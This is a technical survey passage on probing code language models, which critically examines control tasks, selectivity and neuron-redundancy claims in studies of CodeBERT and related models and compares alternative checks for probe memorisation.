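Some labels depend on context as well as form. For example, a probe might be trained to classify names as functions or variables. In `cost(item)`, `cost` is a function, and in `cost * 2` it is probably a variable. A lookup baseline can only predict the more common label for each name. If `count` is a variable in 90% of its occurrences and a method in the other 10%, as in `items.count(x)`, the baseline will be right 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.47 bits, which is the most that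 context could resolve.

An overall accuracy of 91% would be little evidence that the probe had used any context. A better test is the 10% of occurrences in which `count` has its less common role. A lookup table gets all of these wrong, so a probe that gets many of them right without losing accuracy on the rest must have used something besides the token's form.

This test also depends on whether the model can use later tokens. A GPT-style model computes the vector for `cost` before it processes the opening bracket, so any evidence of a call in that vector must come from earlier code, such as a definition of `cost`. A model like CodeBERT can use the bracket itself. A difference between their scores on such a task might therefore reflect the text available to each model rather than how well each represents functions.

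A few Python words are keywords only in some contexts, so a lookup table can mislabel them. In Python 3.10 and later, `match` can introduce a block that compares a value with several patterns, as in `match command:`. Python's designers also kept it legal as an ordinary name, because older programs had often used it that way, as in `match = pattern.search(line)`.

Whether a probing task includes this difficulty depends on how the researcher labels the data. Python's tokenizer gives keywords and ordinary names the same label, so a task that separates them needs another source of labels. Python's list of reserved words is the obvious source, but it omits `match`, so every `match` would be labelled NAME, even when it acts as a keyword. These labels would sometimes be wrong, but they would again be deterministic. Only labels that account for the surrounding syntax, such as those from a parser,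 preserve the distinction.

Even then, accuracy would barely change. If one token in a thousand were ambiguous in this way, a lookup table that got all of them wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points.

Unlike repeated tokens, strings and numbers are often new, but their spelling reveals their class. A Python string has quotation marks around it, sometimes with a prefix of a letter or two, and a number nearly always starts with a digit. Recognising these patterns requires no understanding of the program. Sharma and colleagues describe names, keywords, strings and numbers as ambiguous tokens, but a tokenizer can separate strings and numbers from the other two by their first few characters.

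Probes can also use subtokens as clues to a token's label. The string `"boot_order"` might not appear in the probe's training data, but its quotation marks occur in thousands of other strings. Likewise, a new number may consist of familiar groups of digits. A form-disjoint split would stop a probe from looking up whole tokens but not from recognising these pieces.

Keywords are harder to separate from names by spelling. If `while` were missing from the probe's training data, its letters would not show that it was a keyword and `total` was not. To label it correctly, the probe would have to use context or some similarity between the vector for `while` and those of other keywords. That would be a finding about the model, although the similarity might only reflect which word it was, not how the program used it.

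### Which probing tasks are most exposed

The tasks described so far differ widely in how well a token's form predicts its label. The table ranks them roughly from most to least predictable, based on the label definitions rather than measurements.

| Task | What the form gives away | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token class from a tokenizer | Nearly every label, even for new names, strings and numbers | Some line breaks |
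| Category of a keyword or symbol | The whole label, but only if the form occurred in training | Nothing for familiar forms |
| Role of an identifier | Much of the label, through capitalisation and naming habits | Names with more than one role |
| Kind of syntax-tree node | Part of the label, especially for literal values | Names that can belong to several kinds of node |
| Position of a token in the tree | A most likely answer | The actual arrangement of the program |
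| Data flow, scope and misused variables | Little | Most of the label |

INSPECT's version of the keyword task ranks high in the table, but it is well protected against lookup because the training and test sets share no tokens. In its identifier task, the models saw no surrounding code, so the best score can show what a model associates with a name, but not whether it represents the name's role in a particular program.

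Tasks near the bottom are less prone to this failure. The same variable can be in scope on one line and out of scope on the next, so a probe can't solve the task by memorising a label for each token form. These tasks may still have other shortcuts, such as bracket counts, which could partly stand in for scope.

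## The token-tagging experiment on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT

In 2023, Arushi Sharma, Zefu Hu, Christopher Quinn and Ali Jannesari of Iowa State University applied control tasks to code models. They knew of no earlier study of probe memorisation on source code. They measured memorisation because they wanted to use a probe's weights to find individual activations, which they call neurons, that respond to names, strings or numbers. If the probe had only memorised labels, its weights would mostly show which activations help identify familiar tokens.

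The study has two versions. The 2023 version used Python code and four models. The 2024 version, which Sharma and colleagues published at a workshop of the Automated Software Engineering conference, used Java code and seven models. Both versions report selectivity only for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

### Data, labels and probe

The Python code came from a data set built for cuBERT, an earlier code model. The data set excludes code from CodeBERT's training collection, which guards against memorisation by the code model but not by the probe. The labels came from Python's own tokenizer and fell into 44 classes.

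For each token, Sharma and colleagues stored all 9,984 activations from the starting vector and the twelve layers. They trained a linear probe with an elastic-net penalty, which adds two terms to the usual loss:

loss = −(average log probability of the correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ².

The sums run over all the probe's weights θ. The λ₁ term pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. The λ₂ term discourages very large weights and tends to spread weight across correlated activations. Both λ₁ and λ₂ were 0.00001, a default from earlier NLP research, and training consisted of ten passes through the data.

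Sharma and colleagues chose a linear probe because Hewitt and Liang had found linear probes to be the most selective. But Hewitt and Liang's probes took one layer as input, whereas Sharma and colleagues' probe apparently took all 9,984 activations at once, since its filtered Python scores match those of a probe that used them all. With 44 classes, it would have 439,296 weights, which gives it a lot of room to memorise. A linear probe on one layer would have a thirteenth as many weights, and a probe with 1,000 hidden units on one layer would have less than twice as many.

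Sharma and colleagues built the control task as Hewitt and Liang had.

### Scores before and after filtering

On the original data, the probes labelled 99% of tokens correctly for both models. On the control task, they reached 77% for CodeBERT and 78% for GraphCodeBERT. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the probe memorises "to a large extent", although the control accuracy shows only that the probe is able to memorise.

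The resulting selectivity of 0.21 to 0.22 is not far below the 0.26 that Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached on English parts of speech, so it doesn't by itself suggest that probing works much worse on Python than on English. But a lookup table with no model behind it can reach about 0.20, as the two-line example showed.

To reduce memorisation, Sharma and colleagues filtered the Python data in three steps:

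1. They removed all deterministic tokens, such as `=` and brackets. This left four classes, NAME, KEYWORD, STRING and NUMBER.
2. They trained the probe on code for web development and tested it on code for machine learning, so that the two sets would share fewer naming habits.
3. They removed tokens that occurred in both the training set and the test set.

The filtered Python data had 20,004 training tokens and 2,680 test tokens. The Java data had 12,000 and 2,040, in six classes: identifiers, keywords, strings, numbers, types such as `int`, and modifiers such as `private`. The counts all divide evenly by the number of classes, so the classes were probably equal in size. Random guessing would then be right 25% of the time in Python and about 17% in Java.

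| Data | Model | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 44 classes | CodeBERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Original, 44 classes | GraphCodeBERT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Filtered Python, 4 classes | CodeBERT | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Filtered Python, 4 classes | GraphCodeBERT | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Filtered Java, 6 classes | CodeBERT | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Filtered Java, 6 classes | GraphCodeBERT | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

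The fourth row contains an error, because 0.89 minus 0.35 is 0.54, not 0.64. A control accuracy of 0.25 would give the printed selectivity and also match chance accuracy for four classes, so 0.35 may be a misprint.

The original figures are also suspicious because they are identical in both versions of the study, although the first used Python and the second Java. The Java version describes its numbers as coming from Python snippets, and it gives `False` and `await` as examples of Java keywords, though neither is a keyword in Java. Sharma and colleagues may have carried the original figures over from the Python experiment, which would mean there is no true before-and-after comparison for Java.

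The description of the Java version covers only the removal of deterministic tokens, not the other two steps. The control accuracy still suggests that the training and test sets shared few forms. Java has few modifiers and basic types, so if `private` and `int` had been in both sets, the probe could have memorised their random labels and scored well above chance.

### Where the gain in selectivity comes from

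Sharma and colleagues conclude that removing repetitive and deterministic tokens ensures that probes reflect properties the models encode. The higher selectivity is much weaker evidence for this than it appears, for a reason they don't discuss.

Because the ceiling on control accuracy falls to chance when the two sets share no forms, control accuracy must drop, whatever the model's vectors contain. The change in selectivity is

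gain = (fall in control accuracy) − (fall in real accuracy).

For CodeBERT, selectivity rises by 0.54 − 0.08 = 0.46 on Python and, if the original figures are correct, by 0.62 − 0.13 = 0.49 on Java. The whole gain comes from the fall in control accuracy, and the smaller fall in accuracy on the real task reduces it. Selectivity would have risen this way for any model on which the probe did reasonably well on unseen forms.

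A simple rule can achieve high selectivity on the filtered Python data without any model. Suppose it labels a token STRING if it has quotation marks, NUMBER if it starts with a digit, and NAME otherwise. With four classes of equal size, it gets nearly all the strings, numbers and names right and all the keywords wrong, for an accuracy of about 75%. It could only guess on the control task, so its selectivity is about 50 points. Adding Python's reserved keywords to the rule would bring its accuracy close to 100% and its selectivity to about 75 points, higher than either model's. A probe with high selectivity on this data therefore can't be memorising whole tokens, but it may still be relying on their spelling.

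The drop in real accuracy is more informative, because the filtering doesn't by itself determine its size. Allowing for rounding, the probe mislabelled at most 1.5% of the original tokens. If the four remaining classes made up half of the original tokens, their error rate before filtering was at most 3%. After filtering, it was 9% for CodeBERT and 11% for GraphCodeBERT. This suggests that the probe relied on familiar forms for some of its success.

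But it is hard to tell how much of the drop that explains, because the filtering changed several things at once. The test code came from a different field of programming. The number of classes fell from 44 to four, which should make the task easier, but the new task may also include a harder distinction that the original lacked, between keywords and names, since Python's tokenizer doesn't separate them. A cleaner experiment would have kept the four classes and their proportions fixed, and compared a split with shared forms to one without.

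Python has so few keywords that almost all would normally occur in both web-development and machine-learning code, so removing every shared form should have removed almost the whole KEYWORD class. Sharma and colleagues don't explain how they kept it. The task is useful if they put some keywords in the training set and others in the test set, as INSPECT does, but the probe could still have memorised any keywords that stayed in both.

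### Spelling still explains much of the accuracy

Sharma and colleagues also tested how many layers and neurons the probe needed. They looked for the lowest layers that kept its accuracy within a set tolerance, and used several further methods to find a much smaller set of neurons. These were the results on the filtered Java data:

| Model | Accuracy, all 9,984 neurons (%) | Layers kept | Accuracy, those layers (%) | Neurons in small set | Accuracy, small set (%) |
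|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (English) | 74.61 | 0–6 | 73.87 | 299 | 78.28 |
| RoBERTa (English) | 85.93 | 0–3 | 85.15 | 299 | 85.64 |
| CodeBERT | 88.63 | 0–2 | 88.58 | 299 | 90.05 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 88.38 | 0 | 88.53 | 599 | 89.26 |
| UniXCoder | 84.02 | 0 | 94.51 | 599 | 92.75 |
| CodeGPT (Java) | 85.44 | 0–12 | 82.70 | 299 | 87.05 |
| CodeGPT (Python) | 80.25 | 0 | 79.46 | 49 | 87.84 |

Layer 0 is the starting vector, which contains nothing about the surrounding code. For GraphCodeBERT, this layer alone gave an accuracy of 88.53%, compared with 88.38% for all the layers together, a difference of three tokens on a test set of 2,040. UniXCoder, a code model whose training included syntax trees, scored over ten points higher with layer 0 alone than with all its layers.

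The pattern was even clearer in Python. Using only 199 numbers from UniXCoder's starting vector, a probe labelled 99.03% of the filtered tokens correctly. Hardly any of these tokens needed context to be classified, even though Sharma and colleagues had chosen the four classes because their tokens were supposedly ambiguous.

The starting vectors can hold more than spelling, since the model may have learned similar ones for `if` and `while`. But that similarity is a property of the model's vocabulary and doesn't show how the model represents a token's role in a particular program.

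The results for the English-trained models support the same conclusion. When the probe used all the neurons, RoBERTa reached 85.93% on Java, higher than UniXCoder or either version of CodeGPT and only 2.7 points lower than CodeBERT. However, the selectivity table lists CodeBERT's accuracy on the same filtered task as 0.86, which would make it equal to RoBERTa's. BERT did much worse with all its neurons, but rose to 83.82% when Sharma and colleagues kept only 116 of them.

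Small differences between the models mean little here. CodeGPT (Java) has three scores, 85.44%, 86.67% and 82.70%, for the same full set of 9,984 neurons. The Python results have a larger discrepancy, with GraphCodeBERT's full set scoring 89.29% in one place and 98.21% in another. Sharma and colleagues don't explain these differences, which may come from separate training runs. If the higher GraphCodeBERT figure is right, filtering the data barely reduced its accuracy.

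Sharma and colleagues suggest, but did not run, a different task that would test context more directly. A researcher would mask the names instead of removing familiar tokens, so that the probe had to predict each token's class from what the model had encoded about the surrounding code.

### Ranking neurons by the probe's weights

The main method for finding important neurons was Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which comes from NLP. For each class, it ranks the neurons by the absolute value of their weights in the linear probe, then keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total absolute weight.

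Sharma and colleagues were so concerned about memorisation because, in the original data, a neuron could rank highly for a class just by helping to recognise one very common symbol. Removing such symbols makes this less likely. But if the remaining labels can be predicted from quotation marks and digits, the highest-ranked neurons may simply be those that respond to those characters.

The size of a weight is also an imperfect measure of importance, because a neuron's effect on the probe depends on both its weight and its activation. Suppose one neuron's activation varies between 0 and 0.1 and its weight is 5. It can change a class's score by at most 0.5. Another neuron's activation varies between 0 and 10 and its weight is 1, so it can change the score by up to 10, yet it ranks lower. Putting all activations on the same scale first would avoid this, but neither version of the study mentions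 doing so.

As a check, Sharma and colleagues used a second ranking that needs no probe. If q(c) is a neuron's average activation on tokens of class c, its importance is

r = Σ |q(c) − q(c′)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes. In the Python version, they report that this method allowed similar reductions in the number of neurons, but they left open whether it picked the same ones. The method can't remove the influence of spelling either. A neuron that responds to quotation marks will have a higher average on strings, so it will rank highly with or without a probe.

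They also note a warning from earlier NLP research that a good probe can do well even with a badly chosen set of neurons. A high score for the selected neurons therefore doesn't prove that the ranking found the most important ones.

### "String neurons" and "number neurons"

To interpret the highest-ranked neurons, Sharma and colleagues listed the five words that activated each one most strongly. Some of their examples were:

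| Model and data | Layer and neuron | Top five words | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Python | 0: 217 | `'vlat'`, `'filename'`, `'pm_lat'`, `'flag_entr_ics'`, `'FlagMetals'` | String neuron |
| UniXCoder, Python | 1: 256 | `200`, `201`, `100`, `print`, `111` | Number neuron |
| CodeGPT, Python | 7: 705 | `optional`, `tuple`, `image_ext`, `except`, `'severity'` | Text neuron |
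| CodeGPT (Python), Java | 5: 519 | `79`, `104`, `78`, `118`, `99` | Number neuron |

CodeBERT's string neuron is in layer 0, so the surrounding program can't affect it. It might respond to quotation marks or pieces of the text inside them, but not to how the code uses the string.

Five words are also too few to establish what a neuron responds to. If a quarter of the words were strings and each neuron's top five were random, about one neuron in 1,024 would have five strings at the top. With 9,984 neurons, about ten would look like string neurons by chance. The ranking had narrowed the search to neurons with large weights, so the reported examples are better than random picks. But similar words have similar vectors, which makes lists of a single word type more common than this estimate.

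The top words also don't show what a neuron misses. One CodeBERT neuron responds to some names in a Python sample but not to the names `bbox`, `label` or `np`. Another responds to numbers and keywords but not to `0` or `1`. Sharma and colleagues suggest that several neurons may recognise a class together. They are fairly cautious about these labels and acknowledge that the text neuron could be noise.

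They hoped that changing such neurons could eventually correct a model's mistakes, for instance in detecting security flaws. That would require evidence that the model uses these neurons. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* shows why a neuron's activity isn't enough evidence of this. Yin, Gu and Shen used an existing method to look for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, that are active mainly in one language. They set the chosen neurons to zero while the model wrote code, then counted how often at least one of three attempts at a programming problem passed its tests.

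Removing the supposed Java neurons raised the success rate in Java from 49.39% to 51.51%. Removing the Go neurons lowered the rate by less than one percentage point in Go but by almost seven in C++. Yin and colleagues then devised a score that multiplies a neuron's activation by how strongly the model's loss depends on it. Removing neurons with high scores for one language mainly harmed performance in that language, as it should. Sharma and colleagues did no comparable test of their string and number neurons.

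### Are over 95% of the neurons redundant?

The most prominent claim in both versions is that more than 95% of the neurons are redundant for the tasks and can be removed without much loss of accuracy. To select the small sets of neurons they kept, Sharma and colleagues first chose the layers, as described above. They then grouped neurons with similar activity, using 1 − |correlation| as the distance between them, and kept one at random from each group. Finally, they ranked the remaining neurons by the probe's weights and kept the top ones.

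The probes needed few inputs. In Java, ranking neurons by weight alone reduced their number from 9,984 to between 29 and 409, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points. In Python, a probe using nine neurons from one CodeGPT model reached 87% accuracy.

Much of this redundancy comes from how the neurons are counted. The 9,984 neurons are 768 positions, each measured thirteen times as the running sum grows, so keeping a single layer removes 92.3% of them. Predicting the labels also takes few neurons. Sharma and colleagues suggest that they needed fewer than similar NLP studies, which used around 300 for parts of speech, because their task had only four classes.

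The full set of neurons is also a weak standard of comparison. A probe with access to every layer could ignore everything except the starting vector, so in principle it should do at least as well as a probe on that vector alone. For UniXCoder on Java, it did 10.5 points worse. Sharma and colleagues attribute such cases to noise in the network or to spurious features in the smaller sets. A simpler explanation is that the larger probe had too many weights to fit well with only 12,000 training tokens. UniXCoder's 29 highest-ranked neurons came within 0.6 points of the full set but were eleven points worse than the starting vector alone.

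The claim also covers three tasks on whole snippets, and Sharma and colleagues first trained the models on each of them. One is a yes-or-no task, deciding whether a description matches a piece of code. The probes scored between 46.5% and 54.1% on it with all the neurons, which is close to guessing if the two answers are equally common. Removing neurons could hardly make such scores worse. In clone detection, which means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, CodeBERT's score fell only from 0.805 to 0.799 when the probe used just nine neurons. But training a model on a task tends to put the answer in the summary vector that the probe receives, and a yes-or-no answer can be represented with few neurons.

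The experiment removed neurons from the probe's input, not from the code model. The model still used all its layers and neurons to compute the few activations that the probe received. One heading in the Python version reads that neural models "rely on very few neurons to make predictions", which goes beyond what the experiment tested.

Removing neurons from a model can have a very different effect. In their test on Llama, Yin and colleagues chose 14,304 neurons, about 1% of the total, because they were active across all five languages, and set them to zero. The model then failed every programming problem in every language. These neurons were parts of the modules inside each layer, not entries in the layer's output. The result doesn't contradict the redundancy figures, but it shows that they are a poor guide to which parts of a model can be safely deleted.

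### Later work from the same group

As far as is known, no one has independently replicated the experiment. Hu's (2024) master's thesis, *Redundancy and concept analysis for code models on the token tagging task*, covers the same task and the same seven models, and again concludes that over 95% of neurons are redundant. Sharma's (2024) master's thesis, *Analyzing redundancy in code-trained language models*, repeats the claim for three software-engineering tasks and one in high-performance computing. It also uses the redundancy analysis to make transferring a model to new tasks more efficient. Both theses come from the group that did the original study, so they don't show whether other researchers would get the same results.

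The group has since turned to clustering, which uses no labels that a probe could memorise. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, grouped token vectors into 350 clusters by similarity, then examined what the tokens in each cluster had in common. Very frequent tokens such as `int` and `{` tended to form large, uninformative clusters, so the researchers discarded every token that occurred more than 15,000 times.

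Spelling remained important even in CodeBERT's last layer. Most tokens shared a prefix in 32.9% of the clusters and a suffix in 30.6%. In 328 of the 350 clusters, at least 90% of the tokens had the same syntactic label, but a cluster can meet this threshold even if the model grouped its tokens only by spelling. For example, one cluster contained `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`, which are all variable names and all end in 1.

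## Objections to control tasks, and other checks on a probe

The argument for control tasks is that no representation can contain labels that a researcher drew at random, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. Several researchers have challenged this argument or proposed other ways to detect memorisation.

### Control accuracy depends on the representation too

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the idea on GPT-2, an English language model with 117 million parameters. They used a linear probe, a multilayer probe, and a method of their own with no separate classifier. In that method, they trained a "prefix", a series of 200 vectors that goes before the text, so that the frozen model would produce the label as its next token. They ran all three on the trained model and on a copy with random parameters. The accuracies on parts of speech,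 in percent, were:

| Model | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained | Multilayer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random | Prefix | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random | Multilayer | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

All three probes had much lower control accuracy on the random model, with the prefix falling from 74.48% to 7.66%. Since the probes were the same for both models, Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

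The objection is right, but control tasks are still useful. A probe can memorise a word's label only if it can recognise the word from its vector, and the trained model's vectors evidently make that easier. Control accuracy therefore describes a particular probe on a particular set of vectors, which is what a researcher needs to know to judge whether that probe could have reached its score by memorising. It is a poor basis for ranking probes or layers in general.

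Li and colleagues also argue that the prefix is the best of the three probes because it learns so little from the random model, but that doesn't follow. The prefix can clearly memorise, since on the trained model it learned random labels for about three quarters of the words. It may fail on the random model only because, as they suggest themselves, a prefix is hard to train through twelve layers of noise.

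### Random labels or random vectors

Pimentel and colleagues proposed a "control function", which randomises the vectors instead of the labels. The researcher trains one probe on the real vectors and another on the randomised ones, then compares their losses. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argue in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that the control function and the control task are nearly equivalent.

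Let p be the true probabilities of the labels given the vector, and q the probe's predictions. The probe's average loss is

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss caused by q differing from p, and it is never negative. Zhu and Rudzicz take the equation to support Hewitt and Liang's distinction, since a low loss could come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task. But a small divergence can't produce a low loss by itself, because if the representation contains little information about the label, the loss can't fall much below H(T) however good the probe is.

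They then subtract the loss on the real task from the loss on the control task. With the subscript c for the control task, the result is

loss_c − loss = I(T; R) + KL(p_c ‖ q_c) − KL(p ‖ q) + constant.

The control function leads to the same two divergences. If the probe fits the real and control data equally well, the divergences cancel, and both methods estimate the information in the representation.

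This derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, which is true only until the researcher draws them. Once "walk" has a fixed label, any vector that identifies "walk" also determines that label. If the labels were still independent, no probe could beat guessing on a control task.

The assumption matters a great deal for source code. Suppose that each vector identifies its token and that every token is deterministic. The vector then determines both the real label and the control label, no uncertainty remains about either, and the difference becomes

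loss_c − loss = KL(p_c ‖ q_c) − KL(p ‖ q).

The information term disappears, leaving only how much harder the random labels are for the probe to learn than the real ones.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two methods on parts of speech in English, French and Spanish, using vectors from multilingual BERT and more than 10,000 probe settings. They report that the methods "highly agree with each other", but the rank correlations were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They argue that the accuracy and loss versions of a single method correlate no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. This is a weak standard for agreement, and with correlations this low the two methods would often select different probes.

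### Splits that share no token forms

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, chose not to use a control task. Their linear probes predicted how often a letter occurs in a word, such as "p" in "apple", from the vectors of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. No word appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. A probe that had memorised the count for one word would gain nothing on another, so the researchers argue that control tasks don't apply.

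The probes were right more than 80% of the time at most layers, although the models' own answers to the same question were close to chance. For whole words, the argument against control tasks is sound, because control accuracy can't rise above chance when the two sets share no forms. But Datta and colleagues go too far when they say that the split also makes memorisation "structurally impossible" for words of several subtokens, because subtokens recur across words. A probe could learn, for instance, that words ending in "ness" contain the letter "s" at least twice.

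Their results on single tokens avoid this problem, since no token appeared in more than one set. Probes on one Qwen model still exceeded 90% in the early layers. Even so, a probe could beat chance by estimating a token's length, because longer tokens tend to contain more of any letter. Neither a control task nor a form-disjoint split would reveal that shortcut.

Form-disjoint splits are harder to arrange when the vectors depend on context. Rosa and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, point out that a model needs whole sentences as input, and any two large sets of sentences will share many words. They describe a way round this that Bisazza and Tump used in 2018:

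1. Divide the vocabulary at random into two halves.
2. Run the model on complete sentences.
3. Train the probe only on tokens from one half of the vocabulary, and test it only on tokens from the other.
4. Repeat with new halves and average the results.

Bisazza and Tump noticed that a probe could accurately predict even a meaningless random feature if the same words occurred in training and testing. They prevent this by using different words in each half of the data, although a training vector may still contain traces of neighbouring words from the test half.

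The procedure has two further problems on code. First, many token classes have only one form. If `=` falls in the test half, the training half contains no examples of EQUAL, so the probe can't learn to predict it. A form-disjoint split therefore works only for broader classes such as operators and names, not for most of the 44 classes in the token-tagging experiment. Second, a few symbols make up a large share of all tokens, so the score may depend heavily on which half contains `(`. Averaging accuracy over forms instead of tokens would help. The section on probes of whole programs covers splits by problem or project, which apply the same idea to larger units.

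### Comparing seen with unseen words

Rosa and colleagues have another objection to control tasks. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns when the data contain them, and random labels remove those patterns. A probe may therefore memorise random labels but learn a general rule for the real ones. To find out how much it memorises on the real task, they keep the real labels and compare two groups of words:

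1. Split the training sentences at random into halves A and B.
2. Train the probe on A only.
3. Apply it to the ordinary test set.
4. Measure its accuracy on "seen" words, which occur in A but not B, and on "unseen" words, which occur in B but not A.

The size of the memorisation effect is

accuracy on seen words − accuracy on unseen words.

Each word falls in one half or the other at random, so the two groups have similar frequencies. Simply comparing test words that were in the training set with those that weren't would mostly compare common words with rare ones.

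Rosa and colleagues tried this on a transformer that translates Czech into English. Their probes predicted parts of speech from either the starting vectors or the encoder's output, which includes context. The team repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

| Vectors | Probe | Training sentences | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Linear | 50 | 98.5 | 74.3 | 24.1 |
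| Starting | Linear | 30,000 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 5.4 |
| Starting | Multilayer | 50 | 98.5 | 76.6 | 21.8 |
| Starting | Multilayer | 30,000 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 4.1 |
| Output | Linear | 50 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 3.3 |
| Output | Linear | 30,000 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 0.0 |
| Output | Multilayer | 50 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 4.4 |
| Output | Multilayer | 30,000 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 1.6 |

The effect was much larger for the starting vectors. It shrank as the training set grew, but disappeared only for the linear probe on the encoder's output with the most training data. This is a problem for the advice to limit the training data, which Karmakar and Robbes followed. A smaller training set lowers control accuracy, but it may also leave the probe with too few examples to learn a general rule on the real task.

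The method doesn't measure the memorisation of very common words. A word that occurs in n training sentences has only about a (1/2)ⁿ chance of being in A alone, and the same chance of being in B alone. For a word in ten sentences, that is about one in a thousand. In code, this excludes the operators, brackets and common keywords that a probe can memorise most easily, so the method is mainly useful for names. It also doesn't measure the memorisation of subtokens, as Rosa and colleagues acknowledge.

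### Lookup baselines in code studies

A lookup baseline does cover the common symbols. The researcher calculates

accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the lookup baseline.

Sharma and colleagues knew of no earlier study of probe memorisation on source code, but a year earlier Troshin and Chirkova had compared their probes with two lookup baselines. One used the most frequent syntax-tree path for each subtoken, and the other used the most frequent data-flow link for each pair of tokens. They didn't present these baselines as tests of memorisation or measure how much their probes had memorised, but the baselines gave roughly the score that a probe would get from memorised labels. The probes on every model scored higher.

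A probe can beat a lookup table without using context by recognising familiar subtokens in new names, so a classifier trained on the text itself is a stricter baseline.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, made such a comparison for requests to AI assistants. Linear probes on four language models predicted whether a request needed outside information, whether it needed any processing such as arithmetic, and whether it would change something in the world. There were eight possible combinations, so chance accuracy was 12.5%. The probes got 92.5% to 94.8% of the combinations right, far above chance, but three classifiers that used only the text scored 83.3% to 86.0%.

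Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One gives the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock", then asks for that number. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. Accuracy on these requests fell to 58.2–62.3% for the probes and 35.9–38.6% for the text classifiers. The probes must have used something the text classifiers missed, but the large drop suggests they also relied on wording.

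### Models with random weights

Another common baseline is the same network before training. The researcher trains an identical probe on both networks and calculates

accuracy on the trained model − accuracy on the random model.

In the study by Li and colleagues, this gave the multilayer probe an advantage of 46.1 percentage points on parts of speech. Some of that advantage may have come from vectors that made words easier to recognise, rather than from grammar. The trained model also raised the probe's accuracy on random labels by 23.9 points, although training can't have taught the model anything about those labels. On the random model, the same probe did almost as well with random labels as with real ones, so memorisation could explain nearly all of its score there.

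Which weights are random also matters. Li and colleagues reset the whole model, including its starting vectors. Hewitt and Liang's untrained ELMo layer and the randomised CodeBERT of Hernández López and colleagues kept the trained starting vectors. Keeping them can reverse the comparison between trained and untrained models. Probes memorised more easily from ELMo's untrained layer than from its trained ones, whereas on GPT-2 they memorised more easily from the trained model. It is better to keep the starting vectors when studying what the later layers have learned, and to reset everything when studying what the model has learned as a whole.

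### Counting the bits needed to describe the labels

Accuracy doesn't measure how difficult it was for a probe to reach its score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

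If both had the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gave probability p would cost −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also allow for the cost of obtaining it. In the version that is easier to run, the "online code", Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any predictions, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to shorten the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With P_i for the probability that the probe gives to block i, after training on all the earlier blocks, the total length is

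L = t₁ log₂ K − (log₂ P₂ + log₂ P₃ + … + log₂ P_S),

where S is the number of blocks. The message is short if the probe learns the labels from few examples. Voita and Titov also use a "variational code", which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and report that the two versions agree.

They tested the method on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design with very low selectivity. Lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

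| Layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Length, real | Length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, which holds the starting vectors, the probe was more accurate with random labels than with real ones, but the description length for the random labels was 75% greater. On layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six percentage points, while the description lengths differ by a factor of more than five. Layer 1 also does better than layer 2 on the real task when judged by description length, whereas selectivity suggests the opposite. According to Voita and Titov, description length gave stable results across ten probe designs, so researchers don't need to search for a selective one.

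A short description is not evidence that a model understands context, though, because a lookup table for code is also short. If Bob can recognise each token, Alice can send labels for 80 keywords and symbols in about 80 × log₂ 44 ≈ 437 bits, plus a default label for everything else. Random labels for 10,000 names would take about 54,600 bits. Real labels would therefore have a much shorter description than control labels even if the probe only looked tokens up. A better test compares the description length for a later layer with that for the starting vectors, using the real labels for both.

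### What the representation adds to token identity

Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, makes the comparison with token identity directly. It extends the measure of usable information from Xu and colleagues. If B is a baseline, such as the token's starting vector, the usable information that the representation R adds is

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

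In practice, the researcher trains two probes of the same size, one on B and a row of zeros and the other on B and R. The difference in their losses is the estimate.

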